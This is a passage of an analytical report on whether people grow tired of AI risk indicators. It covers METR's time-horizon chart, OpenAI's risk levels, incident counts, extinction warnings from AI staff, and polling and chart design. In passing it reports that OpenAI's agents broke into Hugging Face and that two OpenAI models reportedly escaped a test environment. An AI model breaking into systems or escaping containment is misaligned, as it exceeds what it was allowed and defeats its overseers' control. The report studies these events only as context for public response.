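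If METR had kept the same task suite, its indicator would have stopped changing, as the terror-alert level for airlines did. Each stronger model would have scored "at least 16 hours", and the public could not have told it from the last one. In November METR released an updated suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evidence, and its title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

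Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These verdicts describe something the time horizon leaves out, but nobody can say how many doublings separate the two verdicts.

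### Longer tasks and greater danger

Unlike a death toll, which counts harm that has already happened, the time horizon measures an ability, which people can use to find security holes and either repair them or break in. The danger from a longer time horizon also depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards surround it and whether it does what its users intend. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

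If the time horizon doubled while safeguards improved enough to offset it, people who paid less attention would not be making a mistake. To demonstrate indicator fatigue, a researcher would first have to show that the danger had kept pace with the models' abilities. That is plausible for some dangers, such as cyberattacks, since the suite includes cybersecurity tasks, but METR's figures can't establish it.

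Critics also doubt that the figure describes real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR took its human times from a very small, biased sample of its peers. METR says its tasks are much tidier than most paid work, and that its human times probably overstate how long an expert would need because the people it timed had little background on each task. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate reveals little about reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI.

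Naam compares the benchmark with records from inside AI companies. He finds that at Google, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is 16 minutes, after he adjusted it upwards for unclear assignments and faulty tools. He puts the estimates derived from METR's chart at 41 times as long for Google and 33 times for OpenAI.

The company figures rose too, though. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours went from 23% in March to 46% in October. Part of the gap may also come from researchers delegating harder work as the models improve, which would make the success rate understate the improvement. Naam's comparison is good evidence that "16 hours" greatly overstates how much ordinary work a model can do alone. It is weaker evidence about how fast the danger is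 growing, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

### Attention has so far grown with the chart

No survey or experiment seems to have measured how the general public responds to the time horizon. Journalists' accounts suggest that people have not tired of it. The Indian Express describes METR's chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and says that no other data on AI has captured the public's attention in the same way. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported in February that the latest result had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". Marcus described another wave of panic on Twitter after the Mythos result in May.

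All of these writers follow AI closely, and articles about a chart are more likely to appear when people are excited about it. We therefore can't tell from these accounts whether a person who read about the 12-hour result in February noticed the 16-hour one in May. The accounts do suggest that both results drew attention because they were surprising. One was above the trend, and the other reached the limit of the test.

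Even informed readers have misjudged how fast time horizons are growing. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She had already assumed exponential growth but underestimated its rate.

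### Straight-line guesses about doubling figures

Most people make a more basic mistake, called exponential growth bias. They underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it multiplies by a constant factor, often by projecting it in a straight line. In METR's figures, the best time horizon in the table rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 to 320 in November. Adding the same number of minutes each month would have given a forecast of about 8 hours for May 2026, while continuing the same monthly percentage growth would have given about 16 hours, the low end of METR's estimate for Mythos Preview.

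Wagenaar and Sagaria found in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975) that people underestimated exponential growth when asked to extend series of numbers and graphs. In some cases two-thirds of participants gave answers below 10% of the correct value. The error was larger when growth was faster, and explaining exponential growth to people did not improve their answers.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested the bias on a real danger in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They ran three studies with Americans in late March 2020, when COVID-19 cases were rising steeply. In the first, participants saw the growth as roughly linear, conservatives more so than liberals. In the other two, participants who were told to avoid this mistake perceived faster growth and supported social distancing more than those who were not.

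The two teams disagree about whether instruction helps, perhaps because they asked participants for different things. Instruction may raise people's rough impression of growth without teaching them to extend a series correctly, and support for a policy probably depends more on the impression. But Lammers and colleagues measured support once, soon after the instruction, when the epidemic was new and frightening. The effect could be smaller for a figure that people have watched double for three years.

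The bias might also slow indicator fatigue, although no one seems to have tested this. People who understand the trend will expect each doubling, but people who expect task length to grow in a straight line will underestimate it by more hours each time. New figures could therefore keep surprising them and stay newsworthy.

METR's best-known chart has a logarithmic scale, so a doubling in task length from 2 minutes to 4 takes up as much height as one from 8 hours to 16, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Under the Weber–Fechner law, height on such a chart is proportional to how large a value feels. The scale helps readers judge whether growth is speeding up, because a faster rate appears as a steeper line. Naam points out that the straight line can hide how large the recent increases are.

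Many readers have trouble with logarithmic scales. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reported an experiment in which Americans saw the same death figures on either a logarithmic or a linear scale. About 41% of the logarithmic group correctly said in which of two weeks more people had died, compared with about 84% of the linear group. The scale also changed how worried people were and which policies they preferred. However, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement* (Sevi and colleagues, 2020) found that the scale made no difference to support for lockdown in a Canadian experiment. The evidence that people misread logarithmic charts is therefore stronger than the evidence that the misreading changes what they want governments to do. Readers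 of METR's chart may understand the scale better, since many of them work in technology or finance, but that advantage would shrink as the chart reached a wider public.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's risk levels are easier to read than a curve. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI rates areas such as cybersecurity and biology separately, so a reader can at least tell which danger a level refers to, unlike with the terror-alert colours or the Doomsday Clock.

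In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first launch it had handled that way. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* described this as a precaution. On 7 August, according to Reuters, the company said it could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

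The company therefore did more at the second step than at the first, which is the opposite of fatigue. Much of this followed from the framework, which ties duties to each level whether or not anyone outside is alarmed. Slovic and colleagues had proposed setting rules in advance for responding to mass atrocities, also so that action would not depend on alarm. However, OpenAI wrote its own rules and can change them.

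No study appears to have compared how much the public noticed the two declarations. A comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because in July, between the two, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Any increase in worry about OpenAI's models from February to September could be due to the break-in rather than the label.

The scale also has no level above Critical, so if OpenAI's next model is twice as capable at cyberattacks, it will get the same label as Astra. People who expect that label will learn almost nothing from it. The first step, "High", is ambiguous too, because it covers both models that have clearly crossed the threshold and models that OpenAI can't show to be below it.

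American officials were reluctant to lower the terror-alert colour because they feared being blamed if an attack followed. AI companies have a reason to declare a higher risk level late, because a higher level requires them to add safeguards and may force them to delay a product. But each new model gets its own rating, so nobody has to announce that an old danger has passed.

### Counting incidents

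The AI Incident Database, which went public in 2020, collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. If it fits the database's definition of an incident, editors attach it to an existing entry or open a new one, so twenty articles about one event count as one incident.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software. The software scans news from around the world, picks out articles that seem to describe AI incidents or hazards, and groups those about the same event. It covers far more articles than volunteers could read, but the monitor depends on it to recognise incidents and match different accounts of them.

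Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the first database to report 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. To see what such a rise can mean, let H be the number of harmful events that really happened and r the share that reached the database. The count is then

C = H × r.

A 56% rise in C could come from 56% more harm with the same share reported, or from no extra harm if the share reported, r, rose from 20% to about 31%. If harm and r rose equally, each would have gone up by about 25%. The count alone can't distinguish these cases, and there are good reasons to think r has been rising. More journalists cover AI, more people know the databases exist, and writers are quicker to mention that a product uses AI.

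H can also grow because people use AI more. If use doubled and incidents rose by 56%, each use would have become safer while total harm increased. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot cares about the risk per use, while a government planning emergency services cares about the total.

The count also gives every entry the same weight, so the attack on Hugging Face adds one, as does a chatbot's false statement that damages one person's reputation. One serious event can matter more than a year's increase in the total. OpenAI says that the working weeks its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that the growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident. Nobody appears to have shown that a rise in either database's total prompted a comparable response from any company or government, or to have measured whether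 the public notices the totals.

Incident counts also depend partly on media attention, a weakness that the time horizon and OpenAI's levels do not share. If editors grow tired of stories about AI mishaps, as the Finnish editors grew tired of the pandemic, fewer incidents reach the news and r falls. The published total could then level off or drop while harm kept growing, and readers would mistake the editors' fatigue for good news.

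## Public warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

People who build AI have also told the public in plain words, without a chart or scale, that it could kill everyone. They have been saying so for more than three years, long enough for an audience to tire of hearing it.

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Later that month senior figures in the field endorsed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten percentage points, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) lists later warnings and the number of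 views some of them received on X.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What they said | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, leaving Google | Human-level AI may be closer than he had thought | None given (newspaper interview) |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | Safety had come second to "shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
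| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | The US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | None given |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

Coxon's post drew at least sixteen times as many views as Leike's and about a hundred times as many as Sharma's. View counts are a crude measure, since one person can produce several and the platform's software promotes some posts over others. A short series is also easily misleading. In February 2026 the fall from Leike's 6.1 million views to Sharma's 1 million looked like fatigue, but seven months later a very similar warning became the most viewed of them all.

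### Why one warning spread

Lichtenberg's explanation is that the audience had changed more than the argument. When Hinton left Google, data centres were not yet a political issue. In February and March 2026, polls on them moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building data centres rapidly was good, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already resented the industry were readier to pass on an accusation against it. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and Coxon resigned after it had turned.

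The July letter doesn't fit this explanation well. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and opposition to data centres was already high, yet Lichtenberg says that no earlier warning drew a political response as fast or as bipartisan as Coxon's. The letter is also evidence against the idea that real incidents made the difference. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Washington as already rattled by the Hugging Face break-in when Coxon resigned. But the employees wrote their letter after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment, when that news was fresher than in September.

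The speaker's standing explains even less, since Coxon was a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, while Hinton has a Nobel Prize. Coxon did have the support of Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and leads its alignment science team. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the warning became much more explosive once Hubinger backed it.

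The odds were not new. Hinton has put them at 10 to 20%, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A rising number therefore can't explain the alarm. The wording might explain it, because Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", whereas Leike had criticised a company's priorities. But Sharma's wording was stark too, and nobody seems to have tested the different wordings against each other.

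Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. Something as arbitrary as which accounts share a post first can start a cascade, and a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. If that is what happened, the 100 million views are weak evidence of how ready the public was to listen, and the next resignation might draw one million views again.

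Five warnings are too few to distinguish between this many explanations. For fatigue, it matters more that the warning was news to most people who saw it. Axios describes a panic that began when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. People can tire only of warnings they have noticed, and few seem to have noticed the earlier ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023 but stayed very low overall. Britain's AI safety summit that November hardly affected them.

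### How worried Americans are

Most surveys on AI capture one moment, and Our World in Data notes that long-run comparable data are rare. The table collects questions that pollsters have asked Americans repeatedly. The first two rows come from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The rest come from YouGov (2023), a second YouGov poll from November 2023, a late 2024 YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). Two figures in one cell come from different months of the same year.

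| Share of Americans who are or expect… | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | | | 46%, 43% | 36% | 37%, 43% | |
| Negative effects of AI on society | | | | 34% | 40%, 47% | 46% |
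| Concerned that AI will cost them their job, hours or pay (workers only) | | | 35% | 35%, 34% | 35% | 36% |

The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely moved since. The first extinction warnings can't explain all of the jump, because ChatGPT had come out in November 2022. The plateau isn't a sign of fatigue, since concern did not fall. Pew's question offers only three answers, so it can't show whether people who were already more concerned than excited became more worried, as a critic could argue they should have when AI models became more capable.

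Only the extinction question shows a decline that looks like fatigue, from 46% in April 2023 to 36% at the end of 2024. The later samples had about 1,100 people and a margin of error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of a ten-point drop. By June 2025 the figure was back at 43%. This recovery could be read as habituation wearing off during a quiet spell, since Lichtenberg lists no major warning between May 2024 and February 2026. But warnings a year apart are much less frequent than the repetition that produces habituation in a laboratory.

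Politics is another possible explanation. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Repetition alone would not predict such a political split, as with the COVID-19 toll.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), a preprint updated in June 2026, dates the change in mood more precisely. It reports a separate automated survey that has asked a new group of eleven Americans every day since April 2024 whether they support further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, support averaged 0.99 in the first thirty daily estimates and 0.46 in the thirty up to the end of May 2026. Support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by about one point a year, so the decline began well before Coxon's post. The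 survey also shows the same partisan gap, with Republicans supporting AI development more than Democrats from December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress.

Pollsters surveyed the public again within days of Coxon's resignation. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that the firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico whether AI might destroy humanity. It found that 17% said it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total appeared in headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). In October 2025, a YouGov survey for Yahoo News had found that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The ten-point difference does not establish a rise, because seeing a moderate risk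 is different from thinking something likely. Without the people who saw only a moderate risk, the Politico figure is 37%.

### How high a priority they give it

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, so the question is a good measure of salience. In every month from March to September 2026, 1% or fewer named the advancement of computers and technology, the category closest to AI, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership. According to Gallup, the September poll began on the 1st, a week before Coxon resigned, so its results can reflect only part of the reaction.

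Pollution and climate change scored no more than 1% either, so a low score doesn't mean that people think a danger is trivial. Trippenbach and colleagues describe June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, which found that people also ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. None of this is evidence of fatigue, because a response must exist before it can wear out, and these figures show no period in which the public treated AI as a leading problem.

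SmarterArticles asks why people who expect machines to destroy them keep using those machines. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But one person giving up a chatbot doesn't make extinction less likely, and people can tell a pollster that extinction is "somewhat likely" without committing to do anything about it. The gap between belief and behaviour would suggest fatigue only if people had once done more about the risk.

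### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Critics have long feared that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines differed between groups in content but not tone.

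The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also showed a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but it was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. Concern about present harms mostly held steady or rose slightly, but in the second experiment people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of significance after the correction, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it.

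So reading extinction news once doesn't seem to use up a limited capacity for worry. The result also counts against the idea that people had stopped responding altogether, because these headlines still had an effect at least eight months after the 2023 statement. But the researchers measured each participant only once and excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment. The similar effects in February and June therefore came from different people, and can't show whether a second exposure has as much effect as the first.

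### Putting a date on the warning

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes a warning about AI more urgent. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no forecast. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment caused by technology, but didn't change which policies they wanted.

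ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast made people more worried about job losses in the next decade than the 2026 forecast did. The researchers suspect that people found the nearer date hard to believe. If they are right, anyone who warns about AI faces a trade-off. A near date lets the public check the warning, which can earn the warner trust, but it may also make the warning less credible when it is issued.

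### Jobs and children, or extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about concrete harms rather than extinction. They offer three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

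Its own evidence is a message test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The test used three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most likely and which was least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups.

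The authors have a stake in the subject. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. One works for the campaign agency Blue State and another for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The paper's stated aim is to mobilise the public in support of regulation. That gives them a reason to find a message that works, but not obviously a reason to find that warnings about extinction don't work. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

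The test's design is a bigger limitation than their affiliations. People chose between messages, which shows which one they prefer but not whether any of them changes what people do. This may be why the paper seems to conflict with Menon and Zhang, whose job warnings left policy views unchanged. People can prefer a message about jobs to 17 others even if it has no more effect than no message at all. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups fit this explanation, since people cared about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

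Coxon's post, less than a year later, drew 100 million views in a few days. This is compatible with the paper, which predicts that a bold extinction message will catch attention and that most people will then dismiss it. Donations, petitions and votes over the following months would be a better test of this prediction.

### Marketing and distraction

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives, who draw attention to future harms, with cigarette makers, who asked for more research into present ones. He points out that Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI law, and that none of them paused afterwards. That September,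 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. He writes that she pushed to weaken much of the law a few months later.

This is evidence of who benefited, but it doesn't show that anyone planned it. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives saw the story was working and kept telling it. AI changed a great deal between 2021 and 2023, which gave politicians another reason to change their language.

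The accusation that AI warnings are marketing returned in September 2026. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon had written that his own post was not a marketing ploy, but Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, says that not every commentator was convinced. The accusation fits him badly, since he had left the company and accused it of irresponsibility. Telling investors that a company has no plan for controlling its product would also be a strange way to market it. Axios adds in the companies' defence that they work with models weeks or months before the public sees them, so they can be warning about something real that nobody outside can check. Accepting that defence requires trust in the companies, but in the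 surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33% who thought they did.

The charge that warnings of AI extinction distract from present harms doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In 2023 an editorial in Nature called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was causing harm today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hoes and Gilardi's results answer the charge for individual readers. But a parliament can't pass two laws as easily as a reader can worry about two things, and as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the results leave open whether extinction talk shifts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

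If people do start to ignore AI warnings, this dispute will make the cause harder to identify. Someone who thinks the warnings are advertising may ignore even the first one she hears, which can't be due to fatigue. A year with fewer warnings would not change her mind, though a warning from someone with nothing to sell might.

### Following the same people

Nobody appears to have followed the same people through repeated AI warnings. Jones recruits new respondents every day, and Menon and Zhang acknowledge that a single survey can't track how views change over months or years. A stable average can hide changes in individual views. YouGov found 43% of Americans concerned about extinction in both November 2023 and June 2025. The total would have been the same if one in ten Americans had grown tired of the subject and stopped worrying while another one in ten had started.

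The best available hint about exposure to warnings points away from fatigue. In YouGov's late-2024 poll, when concern about extinction was at its lowest, 36% of all respondents were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. This second group had presumably heard the most warnings. But worried people may also read more about AI, and some people who tired of the subject may have stopped following it and no longer considered themselves knowledgeable.

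Pew may already be able to do better. Everyone in its June 2026 survey belongs to its American Trends Panel (Pew Research Center, 2026), whose members answer its surveys repeatedly. Pew could look up people who were more concerned than excited in 2023 and see how many have since changed their answer. It would also have to ask which warnings they remembered, because someone who was unmoved by Coxon's post could have been tired of such warnings only if they had heard similar ones before.

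## What the cases share, and how an AI risk indicator could use it

Nobody has followed the same people through repeated AI warnings, so a publisher who wants an AI indicator to stay noticed has to rely on evidence from older cases. The table compares those cases. Its last column rates only the evidence that people tired of the indicator itself, which is often weaker than the evidence that some response to it faded.

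| Case | What rose or repeated | What faded | Likely mechanism | Evidence of indicator fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation experiments | Nothing over time; totals differed between questions | Emotion and action (gifts), in some studies | Weaker sensitivity to large numbers | None direct, and several replications failed |
| COVID-19 death tolls | Daily deaths and the running total | Attention and emotion after the first shock; distancing, though mask wearing rose | Low news value, politics | Moderate that responses faded, weak that the toll was the cause |
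| Temperature | Unusual weeks and yearly records | Attention, while mood still suffered | Shifting baseline | Fairly strong for unusual cold, weaker for heat and for records |
| Lake freezing | Winters without ice | Nobody measured a change over time | Slow change looks like scatter | None; each person saw one chart once |
| Tornado warnings | Warnings, about seven in ten of them false | Trust, and action in some studies | Loss of trust | Conflicting; the effect is probably small |
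| Terror-alert colours | The same yellow level for years | Trust, perhaps attention | Low news value, distrust | Weak; nobody tracked attention |
| Doomsday and AI Safety Clocks | Moves towards midnight | Nothing that anyone has measured | Shrinking moves near the end of a scale, in theory | None |
| AI measures | Task length, risk levels, incident counts | Nothing so far; attention among close followers grew | None needed yet | None; press accounts point the other way |
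| AI warnings | Statements and resignations | Judged risk dipped in 2024, then recovered | Unclear, perhaps politics | Weak |

Attention faded more often than people's estimates of the risk did, but that may only be because attention is easier to measure. Tweets are easy to count, but asking the same people for years how large they think a danger is takes money and patience. The weather research is the strongest because Moore and colleagues measured harm alongside attention. No one in any of the cases withheld an indicator for a while to see whether the response came back, so true habituation remains a guess in every case.

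### Tolls, trends and warnings

A death toll can't be a false alarm, but equal additions to it feel smaller as the total grows. Giving a rate beside the total partly offsets this, judging by research on war deaths per day and by Americans' attention to the COVID-19 surges.

The problem is different with a slow trend such as warming, because people's idea of normal rises with it. Publishing a daily rate would not help, but keeping the point of comparison fixed might.

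A warning about something that has not happened depends on trust in whoever gives it, and presenting the number differently can't create that trust. But the warning can include a date, so that people can check it later. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls so near a date an outlier even among people who fear such risks. By late May 2027 people will know whether either event happened, though "reasonable chance" is vague enough to be consistent with any outcome.

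AI has indicators of all three sorts. The incident databases produce a toll, METR's time horizon is a trend, and the statement that AI could kill everyone is a warning of an event that can happen only once. A fixed baseline would not help an engineer who resigns in protest, nor would a good forecasting record help an incident count. The time horizon gives a publisher the most choices, so most of the design questions below are about it.

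### Which past to compare with

Suppose the time horizon doubles every D months and people judge each figure against the one they remember from L months before. The ratio between the two is

2^(L/D),

which does not depend on the date. If D is four months and L is twelve, the ratio is eight, this year and every year after. "Eight times last year's figure" is alarming news once. By the fourth year it is what everyone expects, although the time horizon has by then grown 4,096-fold. The felt anomaly under steady warming stays constant for the same reason, and the remedy that follows from Moore and colleagues' work is a baseline that never moves, such as the best model of 2023.

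A fixed baseline can turn out to be wrong. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The estimate for Opus 4.5 therefore went from 54 times GPT-4's to 91 times, though neither model had changed. A publisher who uses a fixed baseline should print the old and new multiples together whenever it revises the baseline.

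### A yes/no event

The lake experiments support reporting whether an event has happened rather than a level. Liu and colleagues end their paper by urging communicators to define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions instead of reporting gradual warming. For AI, the event could be the first time a model succeeds in half its attempts at a task that takes a person a full working day.

Apart from the honesty objection to lake charts, a yes/no indicator has nothing new to report once its answer stops changing. This problem is less visible with lakes, because a lake that rarely freezes still freezes now and then. But once one AI system can do a day's work, others that can will almost certainly follow, so the answer stays yes. The publisher needs a series of events, with the next one always undecided.

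### Familiar units

People find it hard to judge whether 150 lives is a lot, and they have the same difficulty with 719 minutes. Princeton's residents noticed the loss of skating but not the change in temperature. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people engage with information they can relate to their own experience. They report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. That is a single episode, and the stories were shocking as well as easy to relate to.

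METR's measure already uses a familiar unit, human working time, and people have read meanings into it that METR did not intend. In a January post on the measure's limits, one of its main developers at METR (2026) writes that many people overstate the precision of the figures and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. METR also has to explain on its tracker that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. A measure in invented points would have caused less confusion, but presumably far fewer people would have noticed it.

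### The METR figures in four forms

The table shows four of METR's figures in four different forms. Each figure is dated by the month in which the company released the model. The fixed baseline is GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023.

| Model | Minutes | Added minutes | Doublings since the row above | Multiple of the 2023 baseline | A full working day's task (8 hours) half the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
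| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 | | | 17 | No |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 | 154 | 1.8 | 61 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 | 106 | 0.6 | 91 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 719 | 399 | 1.2 | 205 | Yes |

The last figure dates from after METR's March 2026 correction, and the other three from before it. If the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 figure by the maximum of 20%, to 256 minutes, the last step would be 1.5 doublings instead of 1.2. Anyone publishing this series should first recompute all four figures by one method.

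Raw minutes make the winter of 2025–26 look like a sudden break. The time horizon grew by about 35 minutes a month between August and November and by 133 minutes a month over the next three months, nearly four times as fast. Measured in doublings, it grew by 0.31 a month in the spring and summer, 0.19 in the autumn and 0.39 in the winter, so growth sped up by a factor of two between autumn and winter. Doublings show an exponential trend better, and they also make the slow autumn easier to see.

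Doublings also have a flaw, because some are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Of the 4.1 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.1 lie inside that easy stretch. The multiple of 205 in the table counts them the same as harder doublings, so a baseline of 30 minutes would be more honest, though it would reduce the multiple to 24. The doublings after February 2025 all lie above 30 minutes, where Fithian finds that difficulty does rise roughly in step with the logarithm of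 human time, so readers can compare them with one another.

The yes in the last column is the easiest entry to understand but also the least certain. METR (2026) estimated 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 in a March post on its modelling assumptions. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowers that to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is below the eight-hour line and changes the answer to no. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent estimates by up to 35%, and a 35% reduction would also put Opus 4.6 just under eight hours. Cotra quotes a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the eight-hour line.

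The switch from no to yes also exaggerates the difference between the two models. METR's post implies that Opus 4.6 could do tasks of roughly an hour 80% of the time, and with a 50% time horizon of 719 minutes that gives the success curve a slope β of about 0.6. On that curve, its chance of completing an eight-hour task is

1/(1 + (480/719)^0.6) = 56%.

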